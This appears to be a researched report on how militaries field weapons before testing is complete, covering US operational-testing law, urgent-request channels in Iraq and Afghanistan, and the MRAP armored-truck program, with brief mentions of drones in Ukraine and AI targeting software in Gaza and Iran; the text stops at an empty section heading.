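# Wartime urgency and the fielding of untested weapons in Iraq, Afghanistan, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

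## What weapons testing is for and what war changes

Armies at war often field equipment and software, meaning they issue it to troops, before completing the tests that peacetime rules require. Examples range from armored trucks to programs that propose targets for air strikes. American forces did this in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Ukraine has done it with drones since 2022. Similar questions apply to the AI software used for strikes in Gaza and, in 2026, Iran. What an army loses by hurrying depends on what it would have learned from the tests, so this section starts with the normal testing process. It describes American rules, mainly because Congress put them into public law.

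### The ordinary route

A weapon begins as a specification that sets requirements such as its range, its weight and how many hours it should run between breakdowns. Developmental testing uses engineering trials to check whether the weapon meets that specification while its builders are still working on it. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary users operate the weapon in realistic conditions, and people independent of the developer judge the result. The government should decide to buy in quantity only after operational testing.

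American law makes that last decision depend on testing. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapons program may not go beyond low-rate initial production (a small first batch used to start the factory line and supply articles for testing) until initial operational testing is complete. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the test plan in writing beforehand, then report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are "effective and suitable for combat". Congress receives the report exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it, though the Secretary may attach comments. The manufacturer's employees may not take part in the test unless they would also run or repair the system in war. A computer simulation or a review of design documents does not count as an operational test on its own.

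However, the law covers only major programs. It also restricts buying weapons in quantity but not using them, so a commander can take a partly tested aircraft to war without anyone breaking it. If the Pentagon sends a system into operations before the final production decision, a separate clause requires the Director to send the Secretary and Congress a report as soon as practicable. The office delivered two of these early fielding reports in fiscal 2009, according to DOT&E's *FY 2009 Annual Report* (2009).

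Congress created the office in 1983, according to the National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition*. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article from POGO, a watchdog group critical of the Pentagon, lists the M16 rifle's deadly malfunctions in combat and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun among the embarrassments that led to the decision.

### Two verdicts, and what they add to a factory trial

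An operational test determines whether a system is operationally effective and operationally suitable. The Pentagon instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so the test evaluates the troops and their equipment together. A system is suitable if the troops who have it can keep it working. Suitability covers reliability, wartime rates of use, maintenance, safety, training and the supply of parts.

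A weapon can perform well against threats and still be judged unsuitable. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* describes one such case, the Navy's new jamming pod for its electronic-warfare aircraft. The pod did as well as the old one against the threats on the test ranges, and sometimes better, but the testers called it "not suitable for supporting operational missions", mostly because they doubted its reliability. Over DOT&E's first 25 years, about a quarter of systems fell short on suitability.

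The test is useful only if its conditions resemble real ones. The 2024 instruction calls for test articles built with the same parts, tools and processes as the production line. It also calls for trained operators, draft maintenance manuals, enemy threats and, where relevant, extreme weather. The weapon is to be tested from end to end, along with every other system it depends on.

Testing a weapon on realistic missions can reveal failures that checks against technical requirements miss. In late 2010 an Air Force wing flew four production-standard Global Hawk Block 30 reconnaissance drones, part of an $8.6 billion program, through missions drawn from war plans and current operations. In its *RQ-4B Global Hawk Block 30 Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2011), DOT&E judged the aircraft not effective for the near-continuous surveillance the Air Force wanted, and not suitable. The cameras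 were mostly fine. The eavesdropping equipment met a key requirement to collect signals across a designated band of frequencies, which an engineer can confirm without flying realistic missions. But when the testers transmitted a script of 10,719 radio emissions, the aircraft detected 3,601 of them, about a third. The testers also followed 75 communications-intelligence missions from the aircraft through the analysts to a finished report, and only six produced the report they should have.

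Some of the problems came from people and procedures, since most of the operators were attempting a realistic mission from start to finish for the first time. Others came from equipment failures. Three aircraft had to provide effective coverage for 55 percent of a 30-day period. In a simulation using reliability data from the test, they did so for 27 percent, because critical parts failed often and the spares ran out.

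None of this would show up reliably on a specification sheet, and some of it would not show up in combat either. The testers knew how many transmissions the drone had missed because they had sent them, but a crew on a real mission knows only about the ones it detects.

Operational tests have limits. DOT&E acknowledges in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across every combat scenario is not feasible. The capabilities of the Navy's extended-range anti-radar missile, for example, exceed what most test facilities can handle, so a meaningful trial requires several ranges working together. Passing an operational test shows that a system worked for typical users against the threats the testers could assemble. This is much stronger evidence than a factory trial provides, but it does not guarantee that the system will work in combat.

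### Immature systems, and three ways around a test

In this report, an immature system is one that troops are using even though it has serious known faults or nobody has measured its performance in realistic conditions. By this definition, a drone that works well is still immature if the only evidence of its performance is the maker's claims.

People who criticize or defend rapid fielding often run together three quite different decisions.

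When the military skips a test, nobody measures how the system performs in realistic conditions, so commanders do not know how well it works. Outsiders can rarely find out either, because there are no results to request. A program can also skip testing by being placed on a purchasing route that fewer independent testers monitor. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), an article on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that in February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programs on one fast-track purchasing route. The office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to sidestep testing required by law. A program missing from the list may still have been tested, but DOT&E was not checking.

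Testing while fielding, or concurrent testing, means that trials continue while the factory is building the equipment and troops are already using it. The results come late, and someone has to take the fixes to equipment that has already shipped. The Pentagon's favorite example is the MRAP, a heavily armored truck. Brigadier General Michael Brogan, who headed the Marine Corps' purchasing command, told Congress in 2009 that the program had carried out every normal step, though not in the normal order, and that testing had exposed important vulnerabilities, which engineers then corrected in the design in near real time. Brogan was describing his own program, but concurrent testing is still very different from not testing. Several programs of the period saved weeks or months by combining testing with the training of the first unit to receive the equipment.

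Fielding a weapon despite a failed test is different again, because the commander knows what is wrong with it. Global Hawk crews were already flying operations worldwide, using slow workarounds, when the test verdict arrived in May 2011. DOT&E recommended repairs and told commanders to expect aborted flights, shortages of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors if they flew the aircraft hard in the meantime. Using the aircraft anyway can be reasonable. At a gentler pace it supplied about 40 percent of the coverage requested, which a commander with no other aircraft overhead might gladly accept. Without the test report, a commander might plan a patrol around continuous coverage that the drone could not provide.

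### What war changes

The strongest argument for hurrying a weapon into use in war is that soldiers die while waiting for it, whereas a delay in peacetime mostly costs money. Suppose a unit loses ten soldiers a month to roadside bombs, and a new device would halve the losses. If the device works, a four-month test means twenty deaths that it would have prevented. If it does not work, early fielding saves nobody and may kill soldiers who trust it and drive down a road they would otherwise have avoided. The case for speed therefore depends on how likely the device is to work, which the test was meant to measure, and on how bad the existing equipment is.

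It also matters who is harmed by a mistake. Soldiers who get an untested truck benefit from getting it sooner, but they also bear the risk of its faults. With software that proposes targets, the attacking force benefits from the speed, while the people in a wrongly chosen building are harmed by the error. The argument that faster fielding saves soldiers' lives therefore needs further justification before it can apply to targeting software.

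War also changes the conditions a test was designed for. Testers choose threats based on what intelligence expects the enemy to have, but an enemy under fire changes his equipment in response to the weapon. Testers normally deal with such changes through follow-on testing, which repeats the evaluation after the system or the threat has changed. The 2024 instruction exempts urgent purchases from follow-on testing and relies on an assessment after deployment instead. In a war like Ukraine's, where drone makers revise software from week to week, even an accurate report on last season's jamming may be of little use.

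Finally, combat supplies data. Troops find out what breaks, and the makers can change it. Repeatedly revising a system in response to what happens to it in combat is called field iteration. Impatient commanders are no longer the only people who hope it can do part of the work of testing. DOT&E's plans for 2026 include using data from the operational use of early software versions, and the office wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational trials. The office gave a good reason for this in 2009: when early tests are unrealistic, faults go unnoticed until the end of a program, when repairs are expensive and sometimes impossible. But making early tests more realistic is different from using combat as a substitute for testing.

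Wartime reasoning has meanwhile spread to purchasing in general. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025, meaning that the Pentagon would accept more uncertainty about what it buys so that troops would not go without. Six months earlier he had ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. Staffing recovered to 45 by September 2025. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) credits the reorganization with streamlining some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. It reported a higher risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of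 one reaching troops.

Checking any of this from outside has become harder. On July 30, 2026, the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, saying that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from scattered details. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports this explanation and the objections to it.

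### Five wars

Roadside bombs became a leading killer of American troops in Iraq after an American-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The Pentagon rushed armored trucks and radio jammers to the troops, often in response to an "urgent operational need", meaning a commander's certified request for something whose absence threatens lives or a mission.

The war in Afghanistan lasted from October 2001 to August 2021. American commanders there wanted protection from the same kind of bomb, as well as surveillance cameras to watch roads and bases, and the Pentagon rushed to supply both.

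After Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's armed forces, volunteers and small companies rushed FPV drones into use. These are small, cheap drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually into the target. Later versions added terminal guidance, software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight without a radio link.

In Gaza, after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli military reportedly relied on target recommendation systems, which rank or propose people and buildings to attack, subject to human approval. The military rushed mainly when using the software and reviewing its proposals.

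In the opening strikes of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reportedly used AI-assisted software to process targets at high speed. Here too, target checking was under as much pressure as the software.

All five cases raise the questions of when the pressure of combat overrides testing and who decides that it should. They also raise the question of whether improving a weapon in the field can replace the test that was cut short. FPV drone operators have an obvious way to learn, since the pilot usually knows within minutes that the video link has failed, but an officer who approves a strike on the wrong building may never find out.

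## How urgent requests from Iraq and Afghanistan became fielded equipment

American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could not wait for the ordinary process for getting new equipment. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010), an audit for the Senate Armed Services Committee, found that confirming a new requirement took up to ten months on average. Budgeting took nearly two years from planning to the first spending, and the purchasing system generally needed two years or more to deliver equipment.

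Commanders with an urgent operational need therefore went through separate channels. The Army had opened one in 1987, and the Marine Corps opened another in 2003. A joint channel handled needs that spanned several services or a whole theater of war. In 2004 the Pentagon set up a small office, the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, to speed up joint requests.

### One request from start to finish

In mid-2007 Multi-National Corps-Iraq, a coalition headquarters, wanted ten vans fitted with X-ray machines for security checkpoints. The machine, called Z-Backscatter, reveals people, weapons and explosives hidden in a vehicle and was already sold commercially.

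A joint request began with a written statement from an officer of colonel's rank or above, who could name a product or just describe a problem. The request went first to the American command in the theater, which endorsed the one for vans on June 9, 2007. Central Command, the headquarters responsible for American operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, then reviewed it and sent it to the Joint Staff in the Pentagon. A panel there, called a Functional Capabilities Board, considered whether the gap threatened lives or the success of a mission. The Joint Staff's deputy director for requirements then decided whether to validate the need.

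After validation, the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell chose a sponsor to oversee the purchase and usually find the money. Requests about roadside bombs generally went to the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which had its own funds from Congress. Most other requests went to one of the services, in this case the Army. The sponsor gave the job to a program office or a laboratory, which placed a contract and shipped the first items to the theater.

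GAO listed funding as the only obstacle to fielding the vans. The Army had combined the ten joint vans with 12 more that a division in Iraq had requested through the Army's own channel, and with 55 other inspection systems, and it paid for all 77 in three installments. Theater commanders had listed the vans as a high priority, but the Army put them in the last installment. The money for the ten joint vans came 293 days after the Joint Chiefs approved the request, and awarding the contract took another four months. The first delivery came 509 days after the theater command's endorsement.

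As a request moved up for approval, reviewers judged how serious the problem was, but not whether a particular product would solve it. The Pentagon made this distinction when it asked GAO to correct a phrase in the draft audit, noting that the Joint Staff validates only needs. Testing therefore fell largely to the organization building or buying the equipment, late in the process and after the time limit had started to run.

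### The power to waive testing rules

Congress had tried to shorten the wait in October 2004, when it gave the Secretary of Defense a rapid acquisition authority in the defense act for fiscal 2005. Wifcon, a federal contracting website, reprints the House committee's explanation on its page *Rapid Acquisition Authority to Respond to Combat Emergencies*. The committee wanted a "quick start" bridge to normal purchasing for cases in which troops had already died and delay would mean more deaths.

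Under section 811 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 108–375* (2004), the Secretary had to determine personally and in writing that troops urgently needed the equipment to fix a shortcoming that had already caused combat deaths. He then named a senior official, who aimed to award a contract within 15 days. That official could waive any law, policy, directive or regulation that he judged, in writing, would needlessly hold up delivery, provided that it dealt with one of these subjects:

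- the setting of the requirement
- the research, development, test and evaluation of the equipment
- the choice of contractor and the award of the contract

So the official could waive testing rules. The wording looks broad enough to cover even the law that limits a major program to a small first batch until operational testing is complete. Congress later narrowed the waiver power. According to fiscal 2011 amendment text reprinted by Wifcon, urgent purchases of a major system had to stay within that limit.

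The authority had other limits from the start. It covered at most $100 million of equipment a year, though the Secretary could take the money from any Pentagon funds available that year. He had to notify Congress within 15 days, and the purchase had to move into the normal system within two years.

The Pentagon rarely used it. Between fiscal 2005 and 2009 GAO counted four uses, worth $170 million in total. Two were for different kinds of bomb jammer, and two were for Sky Warrior, a surveillance and strike drone. Staff at the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell told the auditors that the services showed little interest in asking for it because it could disrupt funding for their existing programs.

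Formal waivers account for very little of the untested equipment in these wars, because the operational-testing law covers only major programs and many urgent purchases were small. The Pentagon's two main purchasing directives did not mention urgent needs. The main pressure on testing came from short schedules. In one case in GAO's 2012 audit *Urgent Warfighter Needs*, the testers asked for three to four months, but the schedule allowed eight weeks. Officials on that and other projects found that it helped to bring testers in early and agree on what they could realistically do in the time.

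### How many requests there were

Before the wars, the Army handled fewer than 10 urgent requests a year by one GAO count and about 20 by another. In 2009 it handled about 290 a month, with no more headquarters staff than before.

That figure greatly overstates how much new equipment was going to war. Army officials estimated that about 97 percent of the requests were for equipment the Army already had. Since late 2003, units deploying for an unusual job had used the same procedure. For example, an artillery unit that was going to fight as infantry needed armored vehicles instead of howitzers. If the estimate is right, only about nine requests a month were for equipment the Army didn't already have, which is still several times the prewar total.

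The other channels handled far fewer requests. The Marine Corps received 574 between December 2001 and November 2009, and the joint database held 283 from August 2004 to February 2010. More than half of the joint requests that reached the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell concerned roadside bombs.

Funding for joint and service urgent needs came to at least $76.9 billion from fiscal 2005 through 2010, according to Pentagon figures in the 2012 GAO audit. The best-known of these purchases were the armored trucks that replaced lighter vehicles in Iraq.

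### Two audits of speed

For the 2010 audit, GAO traced 23 requests (11 joint, 6 Army and 6 Marine Corps) from theater endorsement to first delivery. It reconstructed the dates from documents and interviews because the Pentagon's databases were too unreliable. The auditors picked the cases for variety and importance and left out most requests that had produced nothing, so the sample cannot show how often requests failed. Funding was the main cause of delay in 11 of the 23.

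GAO's 2012 audit had a firmer design. It started from the 70 joint needs that the Joint Staff had validated between April 2008 and December 2010, took all 14 with estimated costs above $100 million and a random 14 of the rest, then dropped three. The remaining 25 needs had led to 45 separate projects, of which 30 had usable schedule data through delivery. Of these, 26 had met the two-year limit or were expected to. The 21 projects that had already delivered took a median of 13 months, and the other nine were expected to take a median of 19.

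Thirteen months is quick by Pentagon standards, but GAO measured from validation, which leaves out the time a request spent in the theater and at Central Command. In the 13 case studies from the earlier audit that had records of this stage, the time from drafting to theater endorsement ranged from 6 to 446 days. Nineteen of the 30 projects were also behind their estimated delivery dates, 12 of them by three months or more. The two-year limit was also generous. The Pentagon's 2004 guidance had set a target of 120 days for the most pressing needs, but the staff of the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell informally extended it to as much as two years because they could seldom meet it.

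Both audits measure only the time to first delivery, so a useless device that arrived early counts as a success. The fastest joint delivery in the 2010 audit was the Razorback, a mower on an armored truck for cutting roadside vegetation that could hide bombs. It reached Iraq 253 days after endorsement, although testing had found many safety concerns. Its crew told the auditors that they had used it on two missions in two months and could clear routes perfectly well without it. On one mission the boom was too short, and on the other standing water kept the truck out.

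### Why immature technology was slow

In the 2010 audit, immature or complicated technology delayed 14 of the 23 cases. Eight of them were joint cases. Two of those requests never led to a delivery, and the other six took 393 days on average.

One urgent request was for a ground-penetrating radar to find bombs buried under roads in Afghanistan. The theater command endorsed the request in October 2007, and the first set arrived 497 days later because engineers still had to develop an experimental system. Despite the delay, JIEDDO decided to produce the radar in large numbers before determining whether it was operationally effective and suitable, according to a Pentagon inspector general finding reported by GAO.

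The two requests that failed outright both led to the Active Denial System, a weapon that drives people back by causing an intense burning sensation on their skin. The Marines wanted it for dispersing crowds, but withdrew their request because it was heavy and too complex to repair in the field. The second request came from a detention center in Iraq. The Pentagon did not want to use the weapon there until troops had used and evaluated it in an operational setting, and Central Command withdrew that request too. This is the clearest case among the 23 of officials refusing to skip an evaluation because a request was urgent. They may have been more cautious because the people at risk were prisoners.

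The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had already recommended in a July 2009 study that urgent requests be screened more strictly. According to GAO's summary, the board said a rapid response must use proven technology and reliable manufacturing. It wanted officials to sort requests at the start and send any that required new technology to the research community as a high priority.

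The Joint Chiefs' 2005 instruction already contained such a rule. It excluded solutions that required new technology, but allowed minor changes to existing systems and the acceleration of work in progress. The Pentagon memorandum that governed the process after validation had no such limit, and GAO could not establish who was supposed to apply the rule. Sponsors complained that requests often overstated how mature a technology was. In May 2005, for example, the coalition headquarters in Iraq asked for bomb-disposal helmets with night vision. The Army's prototype effort failed, JIEDDO took over in 2007, and there was still no working helmet when GAO reported in 2010.

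The 2012 audit complicates this account, because the projects that needed new technology delivered slightly sooner than those that bought finished products:

| Type of solution | Projects delivered | Median months from validation to contract | Median months from contract to first delivery | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing product | 8 | 9.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Modified existing product | 9 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
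| New technology | 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

New technology was slower once a contract existed, as the earlier audit would predict, so its overall lead came from reaching a contract sooner. GAO found that all 13 projects in the lower two rows built on work already under way when they were assigned the urgent need, compared with only three of the eight in the top row. For existing products, officials often had to start by choosing a product and finding the money.

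The lead is also uncertain because it rests on only four new-technology projects, three of which answered the same request for wide-area surveillance. All four missed their own estimated delivery dates, and the table omits projects still in development. The most cautious interpretation is that immature technology slowed the engineering, while finished products could lose just as much time to administrative delays.

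Officials named test activities, late funding and slow contracts as causes of delay, which bears on the argument that wartime forces must cut testing to save time. Projects that could use an existing contract reached the contract stage six months sooner than those that could not. That six-month difference is longer than the three to four months testers had requested in the case where they got eight weeks.

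### No route back from the field

Improving equipment in the field requires knowing how it performs. In 2010 the joint channel had no formal way to report performance to the officials who had approved the purchase. The Army assessed equipment from its own channel and from the joint projects it sponsored, and the Marine Corps was developing a similar process. The Army shared its results, but they addressed Army concerns and did not show whether the equipment had met a joint need.

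The Joint Staff tried to fix this in 2007 by adding a feedback procedure to its instruction. The combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations, such as Central Command) objected that they were busy planning and managing wars, and that federal law made feedback the services' responsibility. The services replied that the needs were joint, so the combatant commands, as the users, should provide the feedback. The draft failed, partly because of this dispute. The Joint Staff started again in 2008 and was still circulating a new draft when GAO reported.

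Record-keeping made the gap worse. None of the databases GAO examined held information on whether equipment worked. Army policy told staff to close a request 120 days after the scheduled delivery if they had heard nothing, so they could close a request even though the equipment had never arrived.

Makers learned of some faults informally. After the Marine Corps began issuing a clip-on thermal rifle sight in July 2008, users sent field-tested sights back for a design change. Of the 45 projects in the 2012 audit, 31 had or planned to have a representative in the theater. But troops rotated, and the unit that received a system was not always the one that had asked for it.

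Angel Fire, an aerial camera system for Iraq, is GAO's main example of what could go wrong. Ground troops wanted to be able, day or night, to spot snipers on rooftops and mortar teams beyond their view, and to review recent events. The theater command endorsed the request on September 15, 2006. A Pentagon decision barred JIEDDO from buying aircraft, so officials split the request, funding sensors (about $19.5 million) through the joint channel and aircraft and services (about $15 million) through the Marine Corps channel. They had the money in place by February 2007.

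By December 2006, JIEDDO had concluded that it could not provide the night coverage because the infrared sensors were too immature. Work continued, and the first aircraft went into service in Iraq about nine months later with daytime cameras only. Further studies confirmed that the infrared picture was too poor. Four aircraft stayed in the theater for more than 18 months. The troops' command withdrew the request in December 2008, and by March 2009 the aircraft were due to return to the United States.

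GAO concluded that Angel Fire did not meet the need, which is true of the request as written. JIEDDO knew before any aircraft deployed that the system lacked night capability. Nobody measured how valuable its daytime coverage was. Joint officials told GAO that the responsible service did not track the system's operational effectiveness and sent no feedback after the first delivery. The Pentagon therefore had no record that could show whether daytime coverage was worth $34.5 million to a patrol under sniper fire.

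### The process after the wars

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to create a feedback channel and began rewriting its policy. The joint channel also got more senior attention in June 2011, when the Secretary of Defense made a committee called the Senior Integration Group the single authority for ranking urgent joint solutions and clearing obstacles. Officials said the group and its predecessor, which dealt with roadside bombs, sped up funding. The median wait for funds fell from about eight months for needs validated in 2008 to about one month for those validated in 2010. The median time to first delivery, including estimates for unfinished projects, fell less, from 22 months to 17.

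Congress put the two-year limit into law for fiscal 2011, and in December 2022 it gave the rapid acquisition authority its own section of the federal code. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, as amended to December 2024, makes the power much easier to use than it was in 2004. A shortcoming that is likely to cause casualties is enough, even if no one has died. The Deputy Secretary may also sign. Separate clauses cover cyberattacks and gaps that affect a current or expected military operation, and each of the three categories has its own limit of $200 million a year. As the Defense Science Board advised, urgent purchases must ordinarily use proven, available technology that needs no substantial development. The Secretary can make exceptions, and prototype programs on the fast-track routes qualify separately.

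Officials may still waive testing rules, but not the section's own requirements. One of these is an operational assessment under procedures set by DOT&E, so the assessment should take place even when officials waive other tests. Whoever decides on deployment must also be told about any shortfall against the original request. The assessment's result is not binding, and the Pentagon may not adopt a procedure that makes a shortfall the determining factor in whether to deploy. Under these rules, somebody would have had to report Angel Fire's missing night camera to the deciding official, who could have sent the aircraft anyway.

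If troops receive a system before operational testing is complete, the law also entitles DOT&E to operational records and data so that it can finish the evaluation. The Secretary determines when and how DOT&E gets them. According to *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, the Director monitors all urgent programs and selects some for closer oversight. For those, the Director approves the test plans and a plan for assessing the equipment after deployment. The office's staff was cut in 2025, so it will probably select few programs.

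## Armored trucks, jammers and surveillance cameras fielded before testing was complete

### Mine-resistant trucks

In February 2005 Marine commanders submitted an urgent request for 1,169 armored vehicles that could protect crews from roadside bombs, rockets and rifle fire. The Marine Corps decided that armored Humvees would be enough. The Humvee was the military's standard light truck, and its flat underside took the full force of a bomb exploding beneath it. Commanders kept asking for a tougher vehicle for another 18 months.

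According to the Congressional Research Service, bomb-disposal and route-clearing teams had already been driving small numbers of tougher, mine-resistant trucks, or MRAPs, since 2003. An MRAP's V-shaped hull deflects a blast to the sides, and its high ground clearance keeps the crew farther from the explosion. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that officials had mishandled the 2005 request, according to *Gates* (Vanden Brook, 2011), a USA Today interview with departing Defense Secretary Robert Gates. Gates said he began backing the trucks after reading in USA Today in 2007 that no Marine had died in 300 attacks on them in Iraq.

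The Marine Corps ordered its first 144 trucks in November 2006, 21 months after the request for them arrived. In early 2007 it signed contracts with nine makers, because no single factory could build enough. It bought four trucks from each for blast and driving tests and placed larger orders as results came in. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) reports that one maker could not deliver its test trucks in time and another's did not meet the minimum requirements. The government accepted 110 trucks from two more makers but never fielded them, because the first phase of testing found too many problems. Those 110 were less than 1 percent of the 14,173 trucks on order by mid-2008, a small loss in return for not having to wait for testing to identify a single best maker.

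Engineers first tested whether the trucks would protect their crews from a bomb. The first phase, from March 2007, combined limited blast and driving tests with a short evaluation by users. The second added more miles, along with radios and other electronics. The third used more powerful bombs and ran each truck for 12,000 miles. The operational test, in which soldiers, sailors and Marines drove missions modeled on those in Iraq and Afghanistan, began around October 2007. Factories had built about 800 trucks by then and almost 10,000 by the time the test ended in June 2008.

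The Pentagon therefore bought and shipped thousands of trucks before anyone knew how reliable they would be over long distances or how well ordinary crews could operate them. Most designs passed the first blast tests, but the driving tests found problems with reliability, handling and safety in every maker's trucks. The Pentagon classified the details of those problems.

The Army's evaluators rated all the trucks operationally effective and operationally suitable, both "with limitations". Size, weight, limited mobility and areas close to the truck that its gun could not reach reduced their effectiveness. Supply problems, payload limits and poor visibility from inside reduced their suitability. Interviews with more than 300 soldiers found that they liked the trucks for convoys, raids and clearing roads, but not for long off-road drives or patrols in cramped city streets, although the smallest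 version had been meant mainly for urban combat.

### Rollovers, and a different truck for Afghanistan

Some of those limitations had already caused accidents. CBS News reported Defense Department figures showing at least 66 MRAP accidents between November 2007 and June 2008. Nearly 40 involved a rollover, attributed in the figures to bad roads, weak bridges or driver error. In an article on the trucks, the Honolulu Advertiser reported that three Green Berets drowned on June 29, 2008, when their vehicle rolled into a canal in Afghanistan.

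The Army did not blame the trucks' design. Its briefing *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicle Rollover* described them as about as stable as other military vehicles their size, and attributed several rollovers to roads or bridges that collapsed under their weight. This is hard to fully reconcile with GAO's finding of handling and safety problems in every design, but both could be true. A 20-ton truck can corner well enough on a test track and still break the edge off a dirt road beside a canal. The accident count leaves out mileage, so it cannot show whether an MRAP was more likely to roll over than a Humvee.

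The military responded to MRAP accidents mainly by training drivers. According to *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents*, a report from the military news service DVIDS, courses concentrated on soft shoulders, corners and canals, and instructors added lessons from accident investigations. Marines at one school had to drive 125 miles before taking the final test, according to *Deploying Marines learn to operate MRAPs* (2009).

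Training could do little about the terrain in Afghanistan, where paved roads were scarce and the mountain passes were rutted. The Pentagon bought a lighter all-terrain version of the truck, the M-ATV, and Gates ordered 5,200 of them in July 2009. GAO put the cost of the program at $12.5 billion. Some of this spending would have been necessary anyway, since the original trucks were better suited to Iraq's roads. But the Pentagon had already bought more than 16,000 of the original trucks when it ordered the M-ATV.

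GAO came to view the program more favorably over time. In 2008 it stressed the risk of having to modify thousands of delivered trucks. A year later GAO's Michael Sullivan (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told Congress that the program had been a success but would be hard to copy. Other programs could imitate its use of proven technology and its few, simple requirements, but most could not get the Pentagon's highest priority rating and almost unlimited money, as the trucks did. MRAP is therefore good evidence for testing a mature design while buying it, but weak evidence about whether the same approach would work for an immature one.

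### How many lives the trucks saved

Everyone in the debate over MRAPs agrees that the trucks resist bombs, but there is disagreement about how many lives they saved. The Pentagon's own estimates have changed a great deal.

In 2011 the program office estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives, 10,000 in Iraq and 30,000 in Afghanistan. It based this on the number of attacks and the number of troops inside the vehicles, but classified the rest of the calculation. By then, 5,979 American service members had died in the two wars. The following year a senior defense official admitted that the figure was too high, and the Pentagon claimed that MRAPs had saved a little over 2,000 lives in Afghanistan, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*.

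A rough calculation suggests that MRAPs could not plausibly have saved 40,000 lives. The Pentagon gave a casualty rate of 6 percent for MRAPs and 22 percent for armored Humvees. If those rates refer to people aboard vehicles that were attacked, MRAPs had 16 fewer casualties per 100 people aboard than armored Humvees. Even if all 16 would have died, a large overestimate because casualties include the wounded, saving 40,000 lives would require 250,000 people to have been aboard MRAPs when they were attacked.

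Claims about the trucks' relative safety also vary. Gates said they were 10 times safer than Humvees in a bomb attack. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said in 2012 that troops were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion in one. He based his figures on examinations of blast sites, craters, damaged trucks and occupants' wounds, according to a USA Today article reposted by the blog Submariners World (2012). The casualty rates above imply a ratio of less than four. The figures may be consistent, since one may count deaths and another all injuries, but the public cannot check any of them.

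Two economists, Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan, asked a different question.

*The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2011) examines whether Army units lost fewer soldiers once they had the trucks, not what happens to a truck in a blast.

Their data covered about a fifth of the Army's battalions in Iraq, month by month, from May 2004 to March 2010. They estimated how many light trucks, medium trucks (factory-armored Humvees) and heavy trucks (MRAPs) each battalion had each month, and how many soldiers it lost. They ran seven versions of a regression, a statistical method for separating the effect of one factor from others. Some versions accounted for differences between units, or for how violent each province was in each month.

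| Vehicle | Cost over a three-year deployment | Infantry deaths avoided per month for every 100 light trucks replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Light truck | $143,000 | (baseline) |
| Armored Humvee | $345,000 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| MRAP | $780,000 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

Replacing 100 armored Humvees with 100 MRAPs costs about $1.2 million more a month. The economists used the common figure of $7.5 million per life saved, so the swap had to prevent roughly two deaths a year to be worth the money. For infantry, the heavy trucks did no better than the medium ones in three of the seven versions. In the other four, each life saved cost between $15.8 million and $424 million. Armored and cavalry units seemed to do worse with either kind of truck, apparently because they drove them in place of heavier tracked vehicles. The economists advised giving MRAPs only to the units in the heaviest fighting.

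Their estimates are imprecise, and most of the infantry results are compatible with no effect. The strongest objection to the paper's main finding, which the paper itself documents, is that MRAPs reached the Army in Iraq during a lull in the fighting. A typical armored Humvee in the data belonged to a unit with casualties on 0.44 days a month, compared with 0.10 for a typical MRAP. When Rohlfs and Sullivan adjusted roughly for this, the cost for infantry fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million per life saved, well within their benchmark for acceptable cost.

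Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist with the Marine Corps who had lobbied for the trucks since 2006, criticized the study in Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012). He objected that the sample was narrow and that the economists had not examined how individual soldiers died. Citing the inspector general, he said that similar bombs killed four to five soldiers in armored Humvees for every one in an MRAP. He also argued that the trucks forced insurgents to change tactics and attack less often. That last point is a real gap in the study, because if MRAPs made a whole province safer, the versions of the analysis that adjust for each province's level of violence would attribute the improvement to the province rather than the trucks. Rohlfs and Sullivan acknowledged that they had not measured any reduction in bomb attacks.

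The two sides' findings are more compatible than their dispute suggests, because a truck can be several times safer in an explosion and still save few lives in a month with few explosions. The timing of the purchase therefore matters. In the economists' data, Army casualties in Iraq peaked around June 2007. The Army there had no MRAPs until about October, and only 423 by January 2008. Most of the lost time was the 21 months between the first request and the first order. Testing did not cause the delay, because trials began a month after the Marine Corps signed the nine contracts.

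### Jammers beside radios

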